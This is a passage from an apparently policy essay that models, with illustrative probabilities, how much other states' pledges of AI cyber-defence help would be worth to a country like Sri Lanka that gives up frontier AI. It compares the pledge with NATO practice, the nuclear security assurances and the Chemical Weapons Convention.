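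Washington's influence goes beyond emergencies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that Washington decides which allies may use the most capable cyber models, and that at first only a few countries, including Britain, could test Mythos. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warns that siding with an AI power does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. This warning applies equally to Sri Lanka and to a medium-sized country that had pledged to defend it.

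### A rough estimate of the pledge's value

A small model helps show how much these dependencies matter. All its inputs are illustrative, because nobody has data on how often states would honour such a pledge.

Suppose that *n* states have pledged. Each agrees to help with probability *p*, and help from a state that agrees works with probability *q*. A given pledger then provides useful help with probability *pq*. If the pledgers act independently, they all fail with probability (1 − *pq*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance that at least one provides useful help is

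1 − (1 − *pq*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If there are five pledgers, with *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.4, each has a one-in-five chance of being useful. The chance that all five fail is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.33, so the chance that at least one provides useful help is about 0.67.

The five might instead accept or refuse together, perhaps because they all need Washington's permission. Half the time, all five would refuse. The other half, all five would try to help, and at least one would succeed with probability 1 − 0.6<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.92. The overall chance of useful help would therefore fall to 0.46. Recruiting more pledgers would hardly improve it, because the chance cannot exceed 0.5 if they all refuse together half the time. Ten pledgers who decided independently would give a chance of 0.89.

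Let *L* be the loss from a serious attack on a state, *s* the chance that the state's own frontier AI would have averted it, and *a* the chance that the pledge does. The expected loss is (1 − *s*)*L* with the state's own AI and (1 − *a*)*L* with the pledge. Giving up its own AI therefore raises the state's expected loss by (*s* − *a*)*L*, so joining the AI agreement is worthwhile only if its other benefits exceed that amount. The table uses *s* = 0.7 and *L* = 100, and assumes that useful help averts the whole loss.

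| Situation | Chance of useful help | Other benefits must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Five pledgers act independently | 0.67 | 3 |
| Five pledgers accept or refuse together | 0.46 | 24 |
| Two pledgers act independently | 0.36 | 34 |
| Five accept or refuse together, and their help works or fails together | 0.20 | 50 |
| No pledge | 0 | 70 |

The row where everyone's help works or fails together represents the case where all pledgers use the same AI model. If that model misses the flaw the attackers are using, five teams relying on it are as likely to miss the flaw as one team.

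These figures are for a single attack that is certain to happen. If the chance of such an attack during the agreement were one in ten, the required benefits would be a tenth as large. But the losses can be serious. When criminals attacked the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021, fuel distribution dropped by 45% and 17 states declared an emergency, according to Jensen.

There may not be five independent pledgers. Only the United States and China clearly have frontier AI of their own, so the row with two pledgers may be more realistic, and Sri Lanka might not want both of them in its networks. More states could pledge if they used American models, but they would then depend on the US government and tend to refuse together.

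The result is also very sensitive to *s*. Sri Lanka is unlikely to build frontier AI even without a pledge, so its own AI might have only a 0.1 chance of averting the attack. The pledge would then leave it better off by 36, before counting any other benefits, even if the pledgers moved together. A country such as South Korea or France could come much closer to building frontier AI and would give up more by stopping. The weak pledge is therefore most attractive to states that are unlikely to build frontier AI anyway, and other states gain the least from their restraint.

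Stronger candidates would need other, larger benefits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, suggests that sharing AI resources and technology could attract states that are not at the forefront. It also describes a certification scheme where members restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. In the model, such a penalty has the same effect as a reward because it makes staying outside less attractive.

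The model leaves out deterrence. An attacker that expected five states to come to Sri Lanka's aid might not attack, but it can estimate the chance of a refusal just as Sri Lanka can.

### The case for easy terms, and the case against

Governments can accept this pledge without much risk because it doesn't require them to keep staff in reserve and they can still refuse any request. NATO's experience suggests that such terms attract offers, since nine allies had made offers within about two years of Britain's. A firmer promise would probably have attracted fewer offers.

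Easy terms also protect secrets that a stricter pledge might expose. A state could make the pledge without revealing which foreign networks it had entered or how capable its unreleased AI models were. An AI-capable state might worry more about revealing its models' capabilities, because rivals would adjust their plans if they knew.

But the pledge is easy to accept because it promises so little. Patell and Guest note that countries usually hold each other to their promises because they expect to deal with each other again. Sri Lanka, though, has little to withhold if the United States breaks its promise. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish leaders for breaking a promise to an adversary, and voters might not care much more about a promise to a small and distant country. As with SCEPVA, the United States could also refuse to help without breaking the pledge.

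Pledgers might be more willing to help in a severe crisis. Jensen expects such a crisis to make NATO's allies readier to take risks. If the same is true of pledgers, one that ignored a defaced website might respond to a national blackout. But Jensen is writing about threats to the alliance itself, and a blackout in Sri Lanka threatens none of the pledgers. If the same attackers were also hitting them, pledgers would feel the urgency but might have no defenders to spare.

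#### The protector as attacker

Ukraine spoke first when the UN Security Council adopted the nuclear assurances in 1995, and its delegate called this "deeply symbolic", according to the record of the *3514th meeting* (1995). Ukraine had joined the NPT after heated debate in its parliament about the consequences for its security, and had agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. Russia was one of the five states offering assurances that day, but it seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

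Resolution 984 concerned nuclear attack, so Russia's conventional invasion did not trigger the promise of help. Still, Ukraine had given up the nuclear weapons on its territory and was later attacked by one of the states that had offered to protect it. A state that pledged AI defence could do more harm than one that pledged help against nuclear attack, because protecting Sri Lanka would give it detailed knowledge of the country's networks. Sri Lanka could reduce the danger by choosing its helpers case by case and asking each pledger for a negative assurance. It could also let rival pledgers check each other's work, if they were willing to cooperate.

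#### Spreading what the agreement restricts

Sri Lanka would give up the ability to build frontier AI, but help under the pledge might still let it use some. Access to an AI model as a service can be enough for an attack. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets.

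A restraining state with generous access to a pledger's model might do the same to a neighbour. To prevent this, the pledger could let only its own staff operate the model, which would be slower, or lock the model's most dangerous functions, which might block some defensive work. The risk is still smaller than if every state built its own frontier AI, because the pledger can watch how Sri Lanka uses the model and cut it off. Sri Lanka, however, would see that power as the weakness of the arrangement.

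#### Other people's conflicts

Pledgers could also be drawn into conflicts they want to avoid. Jensen calls this risk entrapment when it arises between allies. If a Japanese team disabled a Russian server to protect Sri Lanka, Russia might retaliate against Japan. NATO warns in its doctrine that it is hard to judge how those affected will perceive activity in cyberspace, and tells commanders to manage the risk of escalation.

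Voluntary terms handle this problem fairly well for the pledger, which can refuse anything that looks likely to start a conflict. Sri Lanka would have less protection, because Russia could hold it responsible for what the Japanese team did even though it had no command over that team. The draft should let the restraining state veto action against an attacker, a right that SCEPVA does not expressly give the ally receiving help.

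### Firmer versions

Four changes would make the pledge more dependable. The table shows the results of testing them in the same model, with *q* still at 0.4. The effects of each change on governments are guesses.

| Version | Assumption | Chance of useful help if pledgers decide separately | Chance if they decide together | Main cost to the pledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft pledge | Five pledgers, *p* = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.46 | Some embarrassment if it refuses |
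| Published refusals | Five pledgers, *p* = 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.55 | Public pressure, and questions about its reasons |
| Two responders guaranteed | Two are certain to answer, and three have *p* = 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.78 | Staff on call, and no choice during its turn |
| Pre-authorised defensive help | Five pledgers, *p* = 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.83 | Less political control over each case |
| Binding treaty | Only two pledgers, *p* = 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.58 | A legal duty that its parliament may have to approve |

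**Publishing refusals** would be the easiest change. Sri Lanka, or the body that runs the AI agreement, would announce who had refused to help. Refusing would then do some of the damage to a pledger's reputation that Patell and Guest look for. The announcement should wait until the danger had passed, because otherwise the attackers would learn that nobody was coming. Pledgers might also start accepting every request but sending only token help, such as two junior analysts, so the record would have to show what each pledger did as well as how it answered.

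**A minimum number of responders** would mean that two pledgers were on duty at any time and had to respond, while the others could still choose whether to. The guarantee adds most when pledgers would otherwise refuse together, raising the chance of useful help from 0.46 to 0.78. It would add much less if both states on duty used the same company's model, so the rota should pair states with different suppliers. Each pledger would have to keep skilled people available during its turn, and a pledger facing a serious attack at home would badly want to swap.

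**Pre-authorised defensive help** would let governments make the political decisions before an attack. Sri Lanka would agree which systems foreign teams could enter and under what rules. Each pledging government would give its cyber agency standing permission to remove intruders, repair flaws and restore services on those systems. Like NATO's voluntary defensive help, this work would raise few legal or secrecy problems for the helper. Each government would still decide case by case whether to act against the attacker.

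In the model, this version looks better than having frontier AI of one's own, since 0.89 and 0.83 both exceed the 0.7 assumed for *s*. That comparison deserves limited weight, because five helpers get five attempts while the state's own AI gets one. If all five depended on the same AI model and failed together, the chance of useful help would drop to 0.36.

Medium-sized countries could run such a scheme without waiting for the United States or China. Chatham House proposes that an existing network for sharing information about AI risks, which includes the EU, Britain, Kenya and Japan, should support cross-border rapid response teams. These countries' AI models might be weaker, but their decisions to help would depend less on Washington. If five of them were very willing (*p* = 0.9) but only half as effective (*q* = 0.2), and decided independently, the probability of useful help from at least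 one would be 0.63. That is nearly as high as the probability for five reluctant states with better AI.

A binding treaty would place the heaviest burden on pledgers, and the table's figures are based on the assumption that only two states would sign. Two firm pledgers do slightly worse than five weak ones that act independently, but better than five weak ones that act together. A third firm signatory would raise the treaty's figure to 0.74 if the signatories act independently. The choice between a strict treaty and an easy pledge therefore depends on how many states the treaty would put off and how closely the weak pledgers would follow each other.

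The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how a treaty can require help without dictating its form. Under Article X, each member "undertakes to provide assistance through the Organization", meaning the OPCW, which oversees the ban. A member can pay into a voluntary fund, agree in advance to supply help on demand, or declare what it might provide after an appeal. The OPCW's *Ensuring Preparedness* confirms that offering assistance is a requirement.

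Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request help if they consider that someone has used chemical weapons against them, according to India's chemical weapons authority, NACWC. They have also adopted an optional common format for describing the help they could provide. An AI pledge could copy that format and have each pledger state how many people it would send, how quickly, and for what kinds of system. These details would not reveal any secrets, and NATO's allies have never published as much about SCEPVA.

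The comparison with chemical weapons is limited because AI help may require the capability that states exercising restraint have given up. A state can send masks, antidotes and decontamination teams to the victims of a chemical attack without having chemical weapons itself. The NPT is closer in this respect, because five of its members keep the restricted weapon, and the promise of help in that case was much weaker.

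An overly strict treaty could also fail after governments had signed it. Finke argues that states want AI agreements to preserve their sovereignty and leave them a plausible way out, and that they are more likely to break agreements that don't. A government bound to send its best cyber team abroad during a crisis at home might ignore the treaty.

Restraining states could also use a way out to their advantage. The NPT and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, let a member withdraw if it explained what extraordinary events had led it to leave. An AI agreement could count an unanswered request for help as one of these events. Refusing help would then put the whole agreement at risk, and the pledgers presumably value the agreement more than their reputation in Sri Lanka. They would probably take a threat to withdraw seriously if it came from South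 Korea, which might build a powerful model soon after leaving, but would worry much less about one from Sri Lanka.
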